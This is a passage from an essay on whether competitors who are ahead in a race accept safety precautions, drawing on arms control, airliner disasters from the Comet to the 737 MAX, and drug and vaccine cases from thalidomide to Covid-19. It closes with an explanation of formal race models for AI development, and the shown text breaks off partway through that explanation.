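The difficulty of verification explains very little about these decisions, although officials who refuse restraint usually say that they couldn't verify what the other side was doing. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections and the 1991 pledges had no verification, yet the United States gave up weapons in both cases. It refused to ban MIRVs even though McCloy's committee and several of Kissinger's scientific advisers thought it could check a ban from outside. Only the ABM Treaty fits the officials' explanation, because large radars and launch sites are easy to see from space.

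Verification affected how the Soviets behaved after signing arms agreements. They cheated on a huge scale on the Biological Weapons Convention, which nobody could verify. They also broke the ABM Treaty by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, but American satellites found it and Moscow eventually promised to dismantle it.

Perhaps leaders give up a weapon when they expect to lose their lead in it anyway. This explanation fits biological weapons, which many countries could have copied. If it were generally right, the United States would have given up MIRVs too, since Smith's agency was forecasting Soviet MIRVs in 1969 and the CIA had seen the first signs of a programme. Smith expected the lead to disappear, but Nixon and Kissinger hoped to keep it through better technology, and their belief mattered more than the forecast. It is unclear whether the explanation fits missile defence,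 because neither side had a secure lead. It does not fit 1991, when Bush gave up weapons even though the American lead was growing as the Soviet economy collapsed.

Soviet weakness partly explains the 1991 decision, because it made the Soviet Union both less threatening and more likely to lose control of its warheads. By comparison, when Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him, it went on testing. When he announced another halt in October 1991, Congress responded with a law suspending American tests, which Bush signed a year later. Bidgood and Revill suggest that a rival is more likely to reciprocate when both sides are at similar stages of modernising their weapons, and by 1991 both had finished their build-ups.

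The Soviet Union was strong and building quickly between 1969 and 1972, when the United States gave up biological weapons, accepted limits on missile defence and refused to give up MIRVs, so Soviet strength can't explain why Nixon treated the three weapons so differently. A weak rival doesn't always make a leader more careful, either. Russia was much weaker than the United States in 2001, and that probably made it easier for George W. Bush to abandon the ABM Treaty.

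All four decisions fit the military value that American officials saw in each weapon. They thought biological weapons were nearly useless, doubted that missile defence would work against a large attack, and by 1991 had little need for most tactical nuclear weapons, but they thought MIRVs were vital. The testing pause of 1958 to 1961 fits too, because Eisenhower's advisers expected it to preserve an American advantage. The armed services were also much less attached to the weapons that presidents gave up than to MIRVs, about which Krepon describes the Pentagon as "passionate".

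One weakness of this explanation is that officials may play down a weapon's value once they want to be rid of it. The Soviet Union also had a huge nuclear arsenal, yet it decided biological weapons were worth breaking a treaty for. Still, the American assessments of biological weapons and MIRVs came before the decisions, and the documents show officials arguing seriously about them. No president in the four cases gave up a weapon he believed the country needed, even when his own advisers had told him the weapon would make both sides less safe.

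## Airliners, from the Comet to the 737 MAX

Aircraft makers have a motive for caution that weapons programmes lack, because frightened passengers can choose not to fly. They also have a strong motive to hurry. An airline trains its pilots and mechanics on the aircraft it has bought and tends to buy more of the same, so a maker that gets a new type into service first can keep customers for decades.

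### The Comet

The British company de Havilland flew the first jet airliner, the Comet, in July 1949, and the state airline BOAC began carrying passengers in it on 2 May 1952. Boeing's first jet airliner, the 707, entered service in October 1958. De Havilland therefore began about six years ahead of Boeing, which eventually overtook it.

The Comet cruised so high that its cabin had to be pressurized. The pressure stretched the metal skin on each flight, and the skin contracted again as the plane descended. Metal that easily withstands a load once may crack if the load is repeated thousands of times, a process engineers call fatigue. The cracks usually start where stress is concentrated, such as at the corner of a window.

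De Havilland knew about metal fatigue, as did much of the public. In 1948 Nevil Shute, a novelist who had once worked for the company, published a book about an airliner whose tail breaks off from fatigue. The company designed the Comet's cabin to withstand two and a half times its working pressure, when British rules required twice, and assumed that so strong a cabin would also resist fatigue. In 1953, with the Comet already in service, it repeatedly applied the working pressure to a test section, which lasted about 18,000 cycles, the equivalent of many years of flying. But engineers had earlier loaded the same section to twice the working pressure, which slightly stretched the metal at its weakest points and made it more resistant to fatigue than the metal in the Comets that carried passengers.

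On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the island of Elba, killing all 35 people on board. The airline BOAC voluntarily took its Comets out of service the next day. According to *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, engineers then modified the parts they suspected without knowing what had failed. They made about 60 changes, and flights resumed on 23 March, while the navy was still raising the wreckage. On 8 April another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21 people. This time the government withdrew the aircraft's certificate.

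Scientists at the Royal Aircraft Establishment in Farnborough put a whole Comet fuselage in a tank, filled it with water, and pumped more in and out to simulate repeated flights. Water hardly compresses, so a crack would not blow the cabin apart and destroy the evidence. In late June, after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split at the corner of a window. Investigators later found a fatigue crack in the Elba wreckage too. In the official inquiry's *Report on the Accident to Comet G-ALYP*, Cohen blamed fatigue and found nobody negligent. The minister told Parliament that the inquiry could give no definite answer about the Naples crash because nobody could salvage the wreckage (Hansard, 1955).

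De Havilland could certainly have built a tank to test the Comet's cabin for fatigue, which required no new science. The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, reported that one witness told the inquiry he would now advise makers to sacrifice one complete aircraft of every new design to fatigue tests. But a tank test might have reassured the company. *Comet Inquiry*, a news report from November 1954, reports that Percy Walker, who ran the structures department at Farnborough, agreed under cross-examination that the cabin tested in a tank had not failed before the equivalent of 9,000 flying hours. The Comet that crashed near Naples had flown about 2,700. To prevent that crash, a company relying on that one test would have had to retire its cabins at less than a third of the life the test suggested.

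The decision to resume flying is much harder to defend. BOAC had given up ten weeks for safety while its aircraft was years ahead, which few leaders in the weapons races did. But it put the aircraft back in service before anyone had found the cause. A tank test revealed the cause within three months of the Naples crash, and the same test could have begun in January. Boeing's prototype still had not flown when the cause was found, so a pause of six months or a year would have used up only a small part of the lead.

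Instead the Comet lost more than four years. An improved version began flying the Atlantic in October 1958, three weeks before the 707 did. De Havilland built 114 Comets, while Boeing sold more than 800 of its 707s. The crashes were only part of the reason. The 707 was faster and carried about twice as many passengers, so airlines might have preferred it anyway. Boeing, which had been behind, could also read the results of the British investigation and learn about the danger without losing an aircraft to it.

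### The DC-10's cargo door

In the early 1970s two American companies sold very similar airliners to the same customers. McDonnell Douglas put its three-engined DC-10 into service in August 1971. Lockheed, whose engine supplier, Rolls-Royce, had gone bankrupt, followed with the TriStar nearly nine months later, in April 1972.

Many aircraft doors open inwards, so the air in the cabin holds them shut. The DC-10's rear cargo door opened outwards and depended on its latches to stay shut. A baggage handler could force the handle closed when the latches had not fully engaged, and the door would then look safe. If it blew off in flight, the air in the hold would rush out, and the air in the cabin above would push the floor down onto the cables that controlled the tail. In a pressure test on the ground in 1970, a door blew out and part of the floor collapsed.

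The cargo door of American Airlines Flight 96, a McDonnell Douglas DC-10, blew open in flight above Windsor, Ontario, on 12 June 1972. The pilots lost some of their controls but landed in Detroit with all 67 people alive. FAA staff prepared an order that would have required repairs. The agency's head, John Shaffer, instead made an informal agreement by telephone with the president of the manufacturer's Douglas division, who promised to have the door fixed. Accident investigators recommended a lock that could not appear closed when it wasn't, and vents to protect the floor, but the FAA required neither.

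Two weeks after the Windsor accident, Dan Applegate, an engineering director at Convair, the subcontractor that made the door, wrote to his managers. He thought cargo doors would inevitably come open over the next twenty years, and he expected this usually to destroy the aircraft. His managers did not dispute the danger, but they worried that if they raised it with McDonnell Douglas, Convair might have to pay for the redesign, and they didn't pass the warning on.

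On 3 March 1974 the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 blew off shortly after take-off from Paris. The aircraft crashed in a forest, killing all 346 people on board. McDonnell Douglas's records wrongly showed that workers had fitted a part to stop anyone forcing the door handle. The FAA then made the door repairs compulsory.

McDonnell Douglas knew it was ahead and had a precise description of the danger, backed by a test and a near-disaster. The proper repair would have taken each aircraft out of service briefly. A compulsory order would also have been bad publicity during a sales contest, which probably explains why the company preferred an informal arrangement, though Shaffer may simply have thought it quicker. The company stayed ahead after the crash. It sold 386 DC-10s, while Lockheed sold 250 TriStars and gave up making airliners. Neither company made money on its aircraft, because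 the market was too small for both.

### The 737 MAX

Boeing was behind when it began the 737 MAX. In December 2010 its European rival Airbus launched the A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines, and promised that it would use up to 15 per cent less fuel. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) uses internal documents and interviews to reconstruct what followed. In January 2011 the head of Boeing's airliner division told employees that he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s. He preferred a new aircraft towards the end of the decade. That spring the head of American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than ten years, called to say he was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By August Boeing had launched a 737 with new engines. One analyst put the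 cost at about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design.

Airlines would save even more if their pilots could move to the new version without flight simulator training. Boeing made this a design goal and promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots could not fly the old and new versions interchangeably. In 2013 managers turned down an extra check on airspeed readings, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have led to simulator training.

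The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which its wings met the air, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a bad reading could force the aircraft towards the ground.

Employees described this danger years before the crashes. In a simulator test in 2012, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, compared with the four seconds assumed in federal guidance, and called the result "catastrophic". In 2015 an employee asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The team had already planned in 2013 to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system because, according to meeting minutes, presenting it as a new function might bring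 "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 managers made MCAS more powerful. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed without knowing about the change. The committee could not establish whether the two steps were coordinated.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing 189 people. The airline was partly to blame. A crew had faced the same fault the day before and survived by cutting power to the system, but the captain left this out of the maintenance log.

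The FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying while Boeing prepared new software. In December 2018 the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people and bringing the total for the two crashes to 346. Letting the MAX keep flying was worse than letting the Comet resume flights in March 1954, because this time Boeing and the FAA knew what had gone wrong.

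The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure listed production pressure first among its five themes. Senior managers on the 737 MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and one of their slogans was "the value of a day". In 2012 the programme cut 2,000 hours from electronics testing. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory, warned that haste was causing defects. He testified that when he told the head of the programme that the military would have stopped production, the man replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization."

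Democratic staff wrote the report in a prosecutorial tone, but the emails and minutes it quotes are hard to dismiss. They give clearer evidence that MCAS was shaped by the goal of avoiding new training than by the schedule. Pierson complained about workmanship in the factory, whereas the fatal flaw was in the design. Still, both pressures came from Boeing's desire to match the A320neo quickly and cheaply, because an all-new design would have left Airbus alone in the market for years.

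Boeing lost more than it gained by hurrying the 737 MAX. By January 2020 it estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion, far more than the $7 billion it had saved by not designing a new aircraft. In 2019 Airbus delivered more than twice as many airliners as Boeing.

### Why flying became safer

Three cases chosen because people died do not represent the whole industry. A passenger's risk of dying on an American airliner is now below one in 98 million, according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025). MIT Jameel Clinic's *Stratospheric safety standards* calculates from worldwide figures that someone who flew every day would go 25,214 years, on average, before a fatal accident.

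Certification is the most obvious cause. Aircraft makers, like drug companies, must satisfy a regulator before they can sell a product. Since the rule applies to everyone, a leader that spends a year on required tests does not fall a year behind its rivals. Because most of the caution was compulsory, aviation's good record is weaker evidence about leaders than it first appears. This also explains why the gaps in the rules mattered so much for the 737 MAX. Boeing could update a certificate from 1967 without meeting every modern requirement, and some of its own employees did the checking on the FAA's behalf. In a company survey in 2016, 39 per cent of those who answered said they felt undue pressure. An FAA draft review after the first crash found that Boeing had complied with the regulations.

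Airlines and aircraft makers also learn from one another's accidents. Governments investigate crashes and publish their findings, as Britain did with the Comet. Pilots, mechanics and controllers can report mistakes anonymously without punishment, and analysts search the reports for hazards that could cause an accident. Companies benefit more from sharing this knowledge than from keeping it secret, because a crash frightens every airline's passengers.

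Liability also gives companies a reason for care, but it works less reliably. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines, to settle a criminal charge over the 737 MAX. The threat of such payments presumably prevents many bad decisions that nobody hears about. At Convair, though, managers kept Applegate's warning to themselves because they feared having to pay.

Passengers' fear has a limited effect on competition because they can't tell which airline or aircraft is safer. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety. In theory, some should offer extra safety at a higher price, but market failures leave the main airlines offering much the same level. Airlines therefore share an interest in protecting the whole industry's reputation, and none gains much by advertising that it is safer.

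Competition by itself has not made flying more dangerous. In 1978 the United States let airlines choose their own fares and routes, which made the business much more competitive. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, calculated in 1991 that fatal accidents had fallen from 6.3 a year before the change to 3.8 after it. Better aircraft probably explain much of the fall, and the government kept its safety rules. But if competition had led airlines to seriously neglect safety, that should have shown up in these figures.

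Will Hunt's 2020 study *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI* used aviation to test the fear that AI companies will race to the bottom on safety. According to Gupta's *Research summary* (2020), Hunt interviewed people in the industry and found something closer to a gentle race to the top. Companies were using AI to plan routes and predict when parts would need maintenance, but would not let it fly aircraft until standards existed. Military aviation was even more conservative. When an Airbus advertisement hinted that its aircraft were safer than Boeing's, airlines objected so strongly that Airbus withdrew it. Hunt found little evidence that competition would overwhelm safety in aviation, and recommended that governments fund better ways to test AI and encourage companies to share information about failures.

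Hunt's conclusion seems right about aviation, where regulators can refuse a certificate and companies cannot hide a crash. It is less reassuring about industries without those features. Even within aviation, the hours Boeing cut count against the claim that companies invest in testing without prompting. MCAS was not AI, but it was automation with power over the flight controls, and competition helped put it into service before it was safe. Gupta cites the backlash against Boeing as a reason for companies to be careful. It surely is one, but Boeing already had the example of the DC-10 and still was not careful enough.

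### Profits and accidents

If leaders are careless because they can't afford to be careful, companies with money to spare should be safer. Rose (1990) tested this in *Profitability and Product Quality*, using data on 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its previous year's operating margin, the share of revenue left after running costs. Using the previous year's margin reduces the risk of mistaking a drop in profit caused by an accident for a cause of that accident.

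Rose used a Poisson model, which suits counts of rare events such as accidents. In the model, the expected number of accidents is the number of flights multiplied by an accident rate that depends on the margin and other conditions. She allowed for the length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of foreign flights, the hazards of flying in Alaska and changes that affected every airline in a given year.

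In Rose's data, a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference, went with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. For an average airline in the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million flights instead of 3.42. This estimate was imprecise, but the effect was larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years. That makes it unlikely that the link arose simply because good managers produced both profits and safety.

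The effect was strongest among the smaller airlines. The largest showed no clear link between profits and accidents, although the data were too limited to prove that the groups differed. Rose suggests that regulators may watch large airlines more closely, or that large airlines can borrow more easily. Either would leave smaller airlines with more freedom to cut safety in a bad year.

A later study by Peter Madsen of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates this. Airlines were safest when their profits were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU, his university. They were less safe when profits were close to the target and a small saving might decide whether managers met it. That sounds more like the 737 MAX programme, with its deadline and its promise to Southwest, than like a company short of money.

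Neither study measured how far ahead a company was of its competitors. An airline with a good profit margin has money, which is different from the time a maker has when it is years ahead, and a company can have either without the other. Rose's result supports the modest claim that slack improves safety somewhat when a company would otherwise struggle to pay for it. Boeing wasn't struggling, since it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares between 2013 and 2019, the years in which it developed and sold the 737 MAX.

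## Drugs and vaccines, from thalidomide to Covid-19

In October 1957 the West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sleeping pill called Contergan, which people could buy from pharmacists without a prescription. Airliners needed a government certificate before they could carry passengers, but West Germany had no standard procedure even for testing a new drug on people.

Contergan's main competitor was Doriden, which the Swiss company Ciba had launched in 1955. Contergan's great advantage was that it seemed harmless. Ruthenberg recounts in *About the Futile Dream of an Entirely Riskless and Fully Effective Remedy* (2016) that Grünenthal's researchers could not find a dose that killed their mice. By 1960 the drug brought in almost half of the company's turnover.

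By then doctors were also reporting side effects, including nerve damage that caused pain and tingling in the hands and feet. Some wanted the drug sold only by prescription. In April 1960 Heinrich Mückter, Grünenthal's head of research, wrote in an internal document that "everything must be done to avoid prescription enforcement", because so much of the money came from over-the-counter sales. The company dropped its opposition about a year later. Medical Xpress (2012) describes court papers alleging that Grünenthal's lawyers repeatedly warned it in 1961 that it had been negligent. The papers also allege that some of its staff were refusing to take the drug about six months before it left the market.

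Thalidomide also harmed babies in the womb, and many were born with badly shortened arms or legs. Estimates of the number affected go up to about 10,000. Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, traced the malformations to thalidomide and telephoned Mückter on 15 November 1961. Grünenthal withdrew the drug on 27 November, the day after a newspaper published Lenz's suspicions.

The nerve damage is better evidence of how the company treated a danger it knew about, because there is little sign that it understood the threat to unborn children before 1961. Doctors had given it specific reports of the nerve damage, but it resisted a simple precaution because it wanted to protect its sales.

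*The History of Thalidomide* reports that nobody gave the drug to pregnant animals before people took it, and that researchers produced malformations in rats and rabbits within five months of identifying the danger. Ruthenberg says that rabbits react much as humans do but rats and mice do not. If so, tests on mice alone might have falsely reassured Grünenthal, just as a tank test might have falsely reassured the makers of the Comet.

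### Kelsey and the law of 1962

The American company Richardson-Merrell applied in September 1960 to sell thalidomide in the United States. The application went to Frances Kelsey, a doctor and pharmacologist who had just joined the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). If the agency did not object within 60 days, the drug would go on sale automatically. Smithsonian Magazine reports that Kelsey found the application contained too few clinical reports, most of them testimonials from doctors. According to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*, she declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She kept finding reasons to do so again.

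That winter a British doctor published reports of nerve damage in long-term users, and Kelsey began to wonder what such a drug might do to a fetus. KevinMD's *How one woman prevented a pharmaceutical disaster* (2019) quotes her memo of 26 September 1961, which records that she raised this worry with Merrell's representative as he pressed for a decision in time for Christmas, the best season for sleeping pills. Lenz's warning became public two months later, and Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962.

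Merrell might have discovered thalidomide's danger before Lenz did if it had run a genuine trial. It was already supplying the drug to American doctors for what it called trials. One of them, the Cincinnati obstetrician Ray Nulsen, put his name to a favourable article about its use in late pregnancy that Merrell's medical director had written. Ruthenberg reports that Nulsen must also have given the drug to women earlier in pregnancy, when it can cause malformations, and that he delivered more than a dozen babies who were stillborn or had the typical malformations.

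The thalidomide scandal helped a stalled drug bill pass Congress, and President Kennedy signed it in October 1962. Companies now had to show through well-controlled trials that a drug was effective as well as safe, and the FDA had to approve each drug explicitly. The efficacy requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because the drug did help people sleep, and Kelsey had already blocked it under the old law. But trials large enough to show a benefit also give side effects more time to appear.

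Like aircraft certification, the new law let a leader be careful without falling behind. If a company that is nine months ahead chooses on its own to run two more years of trials, its rival will reach the market fifteen months before it. If the law requires both to run the same trials, the leader keeps its nine months. It still has reason to complain, because it loses two years of sales and part of its patent's life.

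Delaying a useful drug also harms patients. A regulator can bind only companies that want to sell in its country. Canada, for example, allowed the sale of thalidomide while Kelsey was holding it up in Washington.

### Lovastatin

Merck, another American company, took a much larger voluntary precaution in 1980 while developing lovastatin, which later became the first statin on the market. Statins lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme that the liver needs to make it. Akira Endo had found the first statin, compactin, in a mould while working for the Japanese company Sankyo. Merck studied a sample of compactin and then found lovastatin in another mould. According to American Scientist's *Statins* (2008), the two molecules differ by a single small group of atoms.

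Merck's lead in lovastatin was small. Endo, who had left Sankyo, independently isolated the same compound at about the same time. He applied for a patent four months before Merck did, according to *Akira Endo*, an article on his career. Sankyo was ahead in clinical trials, having started testing compactin on a larger group of patients in the summer of 1979.

Sankyo halted those trials in August 1980. Merck heard a rumour that compactin had caused tumours in dogs, and in September its head of research, Roy Vagelos, stopped the trials of lovastatin. The company recalled its samples, told the FDA, and asked the trial doctors to check their few patients carefully for cancer. American Scientist describes the rumoured tumours as intestinal, while MDedge reports suspected lymphomas, cancers of the immune system, in dogs given 100 or 200 milligrams per kilogram daily for two years. People in the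 Japanese trials took at most 60 milligrams a day, or about one milligram per kilogram for a 60-kilogram person.

Vagelos flew to Japan and offered to share lovastatin with Sankyo there if it would help settle the question. The executives he met said they wanted to cooperate but couldn't. That left Merck without data to judge the danger, so it waited.

Doctors outside the company helped end the pause. In 1982 three heart specialists visited Merck. One of them, Roger Illingworth, told Vagelos that "high cholesterol is killing people", according to *Blockbusters*, a chapter of Vagelos's memoir (Vagelos and Galambos, 2009). Illingworth and his colleagues wanted lovastatin for patients with dangerously high cholesterol whom other treatments had failed. For these patients, the immediate risk of a heart attack mattered much more than a possible risk of cancer years later. The FDA agreed in July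 1982, and Merck supplied the drug. It worked very well, with few side effects.

The FDA's historian, Junod (2007), writes in *Statins* that the FDA, rather than Merck, decided to let the trials proceed, though she admits that the report she cites does not make this clear. Merck restarted animal studies in August 1982 and began its own programme of human trials in March 1984. NDHI's *Medical Innovation* reports that long-term studies in dogs found no tumours. Merck applied for approval in November 1986, and the FDA granted it on 1 September 1987, after 290 days according to Pink Sheet's *Mevacor (Lovastatin) Approval After Nine-Month FDA Review*.

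Merck stopped giving lovastatin to patients for almost two years and didn't start full trials of its own for three and a half, but it was still first to market. *Merck(A)*, a business-school case study by Williams, Jacks and colleagues, reports that lovastatin, sold as Mevacor, sold more in its first twelve months than any earlier prescription drug in the United States. In 1990 it had 60 per cent of the American market for cholesterol drugs, according to Pink Sheet. Pravastatin, Sankyo's replacement for compactin, didn't reach the United States until 1991. Merck led statin sales until Lipitor, which arrived in 1997, overtook Merck's second statin, Zocor.

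This is good evidence that a company can stop over an unconfirmed danger and keep its lead. But Merck paused for much longer than any lead it could have counted on, and it stayed first largely because the same rumour had led Sankyo to stop too. The rumour therefore had an effect rather like a rule that applied to both companies.

Merck was also giving up less than it may seem now. Nobody had yet proved that lowering cholesterol with drugs prevented heart disease, and a large trial of an older drug, clofibrate, had found more deaths among the patients who took it. Another older drug, Richardson-Merrell's triparanol, had left the market in 1962 after causing cataracts. The company had seen cataracts in rats and dogs but omitted them from its data. Much of the story draws on Vagelos's memoir, which naturally shows him in a good light, but the FDA's history confirms that he stopped the trials.

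The caution also harmed patients, since the rumour about the dogs was never confirmed. Some people with very high cholesterol presumably died in the early 1980s because they could not get a drug that Merck already had.

### Baycol and Vioxx

When the German company Bayer launched cerivastatin in the United States in 1998, as Baycol, five other statins were already on sale there. American doctors wrote nearly 10 million prescriptions for it in three years, according to Science News' *Dangerous Practices*. The drug turned out to cause muscle breakdown, which can destroy the kidneys, far more often than other statins did. Bayer withdrew it in August 2001, when the FDA had reports of 31 American deaths.

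More testing before the launch might not have caught this, because three deaths per million prescriptions are too few to show up in a trial of several thousand people. Bayer's behaviour afterwards is harder to defend. Many of the victims had also taken gemfibrozil, another cholesterol drug, and in 1990 FDA scientists had published a warning about combining it with lovastatin. Company documents that emerged in lawsuits show that Bayer had reports of the same problem with Baycol within about a hundred days of its launch. Bayer took more than eighteen months to tell doctors not to prescribe the two together. Meanwhile it sought approval for higher doses, which would compete better with Lipitor but carried more risk.

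Merck behaved differently over Vioxx, a painkiller for arthritis, than it had over lovastatin. Vioxx went on sale in May 1999, a few months after a very similar drug, Celebrex, and the two companies advertised heavily to compete for the market. Both drugs were supposed to be easier on the stomach than older painkillers. In March 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients confirmed this for Vioxx, but it also found that 0.4 per cent of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1 per cent of those taking an older painkiller, naproxen.

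Merck argued that naproxen must have protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether naproxen had lowered the risk or Vioxx had raised it. Merck kept selling Vioxx without running a trial designed to find out, and the FDA did not get a warning about heart attacks onto the label until April 2002. In September 2004, another trial, testing whether Vioxx prevented bowel growths, found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug as among those taking a placebo. Merck then withdrew Vioxx voluntarily, giving up annual sales of about $2.5 billion.

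Two months later, David Graham, an FDA safety officer, told the Senate Finance Committee that Vioxx had probably caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States (*FDA, Merck, and Vioxx*, 2005). His superiors disputed the estimate.

Merck stopped work on lovastatin in 1980 because of a rumour about another company's drug in dogs, but in 2000 it carried on with Vioxx despite a result from that drug in people. Its managers had changed by then, Vagelos having retired in 1994. Merck also had more to lose commercially in 2000. Lovastatin had no sales in 1980, and development of its nearest rival had stopped, while Vioxx was already earning a great deal and any patient who gave it up could switch to Celebrex.

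### Approvals just before the deadline

*News Briefs*, a digest for clinicians, lists Vioxx and Baycol among the drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline. The deadlines date from 1992, when Congress let the agency charge companies for drug reviews in return for faster decisions. The FDA promised to decide on 90 per cent of applications within a fixed time, which later became ten months for most drugs and six for urgent ones. The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

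In a March 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues tested the effect of the deadlines. They measured harm by whether a drug later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that one or the other happened to 14 per cent of the 97 drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, compared with 3 per cent of the other 216.

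Janet Woodcock, who ran drug evaluation at the FDA, replied that the deadlines were only guidelines and that the agency would not approve a drug it wasn't ready to approve. The FDA also found mistakes in the data. Carpenter accepted some of the corrections and said the agency's records had errors too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the new figures as 15 per cent of 88 drugs and 5 per cent of 226. The ratio had fallen from more than four to one to about three to one.

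Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals piled up before deadlines and that the drugs approved then again had worse safety records. They suggested that officials had run short of time for the last stages of a review, when they settle warnings and plans for managing risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the link was no longer statistically significant after they used cleaner data and adjusted for other differences between the drugs. Neither side was entirely disinterested, and Nardinelli was an FDA economist.

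Difficult drugs may take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) partly avoids this problem by looking at approval dates. Regulators around the world approve unusually many drugs in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and patients suffer more serious side effects from those drugs. Drugs whose reviews end at these times are unlikely to be inherently more dangerous, so haste among regulators probably does some harm, although Carpenter's figures are an unreliable guide to how much. Even when a law binds every company, companies can still press the regulator to hurry, as Merrell did with Kelsey.

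### The Covid-19 vaccines

In 2020 that pressure came from presidents as well as companies. On 11 August, Vladimir Putin announced that Russia had registered the world's first Covid-19 vaccine for general use, after it had been tested in 76 people. The government named it Sputnik V, after the satellite, and did not begin the large trial until after registration.

Sputnik V seems to have worked. Its developers reported in February 2021 that it prevented about 92 per cent of cases, though outside scientists questioned their data. But Russia gained little from registering it so early. Mass vaccination began in Moscow on 5 December 2020, only three days before Britain began using a vaccine that had been tested in a trial of more than 40,000 people. Many Russians didn't trust Sputnik V, and in a survey early in 2021 most said they were unwilling to take it.

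In the United States, President Trump was saying that a vaccine might be ready before the election on 3 November. On 8 September the heads of nine companies, including Pfizer, Moderna, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson, pledged to apply for approval only after large trials had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. The pledge added little to their obligations, because the FDA already expected such trials. It mainly protected them against the risk that Trump would press the agency to accept less evidence and that a rival would take advantage.

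The FDA added a further delay because it wanted at least half the people in a trial to have been followed for two months after their last dose. Most serious side effects of vaccines appear within six weeks. The White House held up the rule, and the agency published it on 6 October in papers for an advisory meeting. Pfizer had hoped for a result in October. It announced one on 9 November and applied for authorisation on 20 November, once it had enough follow-up, so the rule apparently held it back by less than two weeks. The FDA authorised the vaccine on 11 December. Even short delays mattered by then, because Covid-19 was killing more than 2,000 Americans a day.

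Other delays were the companies' own choice. AstraZeneca, which many people had considered the leader that summer, stopped its trials around the world on 6 September after a British volunteer developed what looked like inflammation of the spinal cord. British regulators let it resume within a week, but the FDA kept the American trial closed until 23 October, so only the first few days of that delay were voluntary. Johnson & Johnson paused its trial on 12 October over one volunteer's unexplained illness and restarted after eleven days.

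Moderna also slowed recruitment in September, after pressure from government scientists, to include more people from the minority groups that the disease was hitting hardest. It had started its large trial on the same day as Pfizer but applied for emergency authorization ten days after Pfizer did. The slower recruitment may have contributed to the delay, but Moderna also left a week longer between its two doses.

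AstraZeneca did lose its lead. Britain authorised its vaccine four weeks after Pfizer's, and the United States never authorised it. The long pause in the American trial was only one reason. The company had also mistakenly given some volunteers half a dose, which confused regulators. But coming second mattered less than usual in this race, because governments had ordered hundreds of millions of doses from several companies before anyone knew which vaccines would work.

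The volunteer whose illness stopped the Johnson & Johnson trial had a rare blood clot in the brain. The company found no clear evidence that the vaccine had caused it. In April 2021, after nearly seven million Americans had received the vaccine, regulators found six similar cases and recommended pausing its use.

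## What race models and experiments predict

Laws that apply to every aircraft or drug maker let a leader be careful without falling behind. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models to predict what a leader will do when no such law exists. Each model reduces a race to a few numbers, such as the size of the lead and how bad losing would be. The modellers then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no competitor could do better by changing only its own choice. This method can show when caution would benefit a leader, but not how real leaders behave.

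### Two teams and a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which most of the later papers cite, models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team receives a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, so any increase in safety lowers the score by the same amount. This is a very simple safety-performance trade-off, the speed or capability a competitor must give up for a given gain in safety. The team with the highest score builds the AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 0.3.

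A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by choosing a safety below *s* − Δ. Its payoff would then be just under *s* − Δ, the probability that its AI works. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*. The laggard will therefore accept defeat only if

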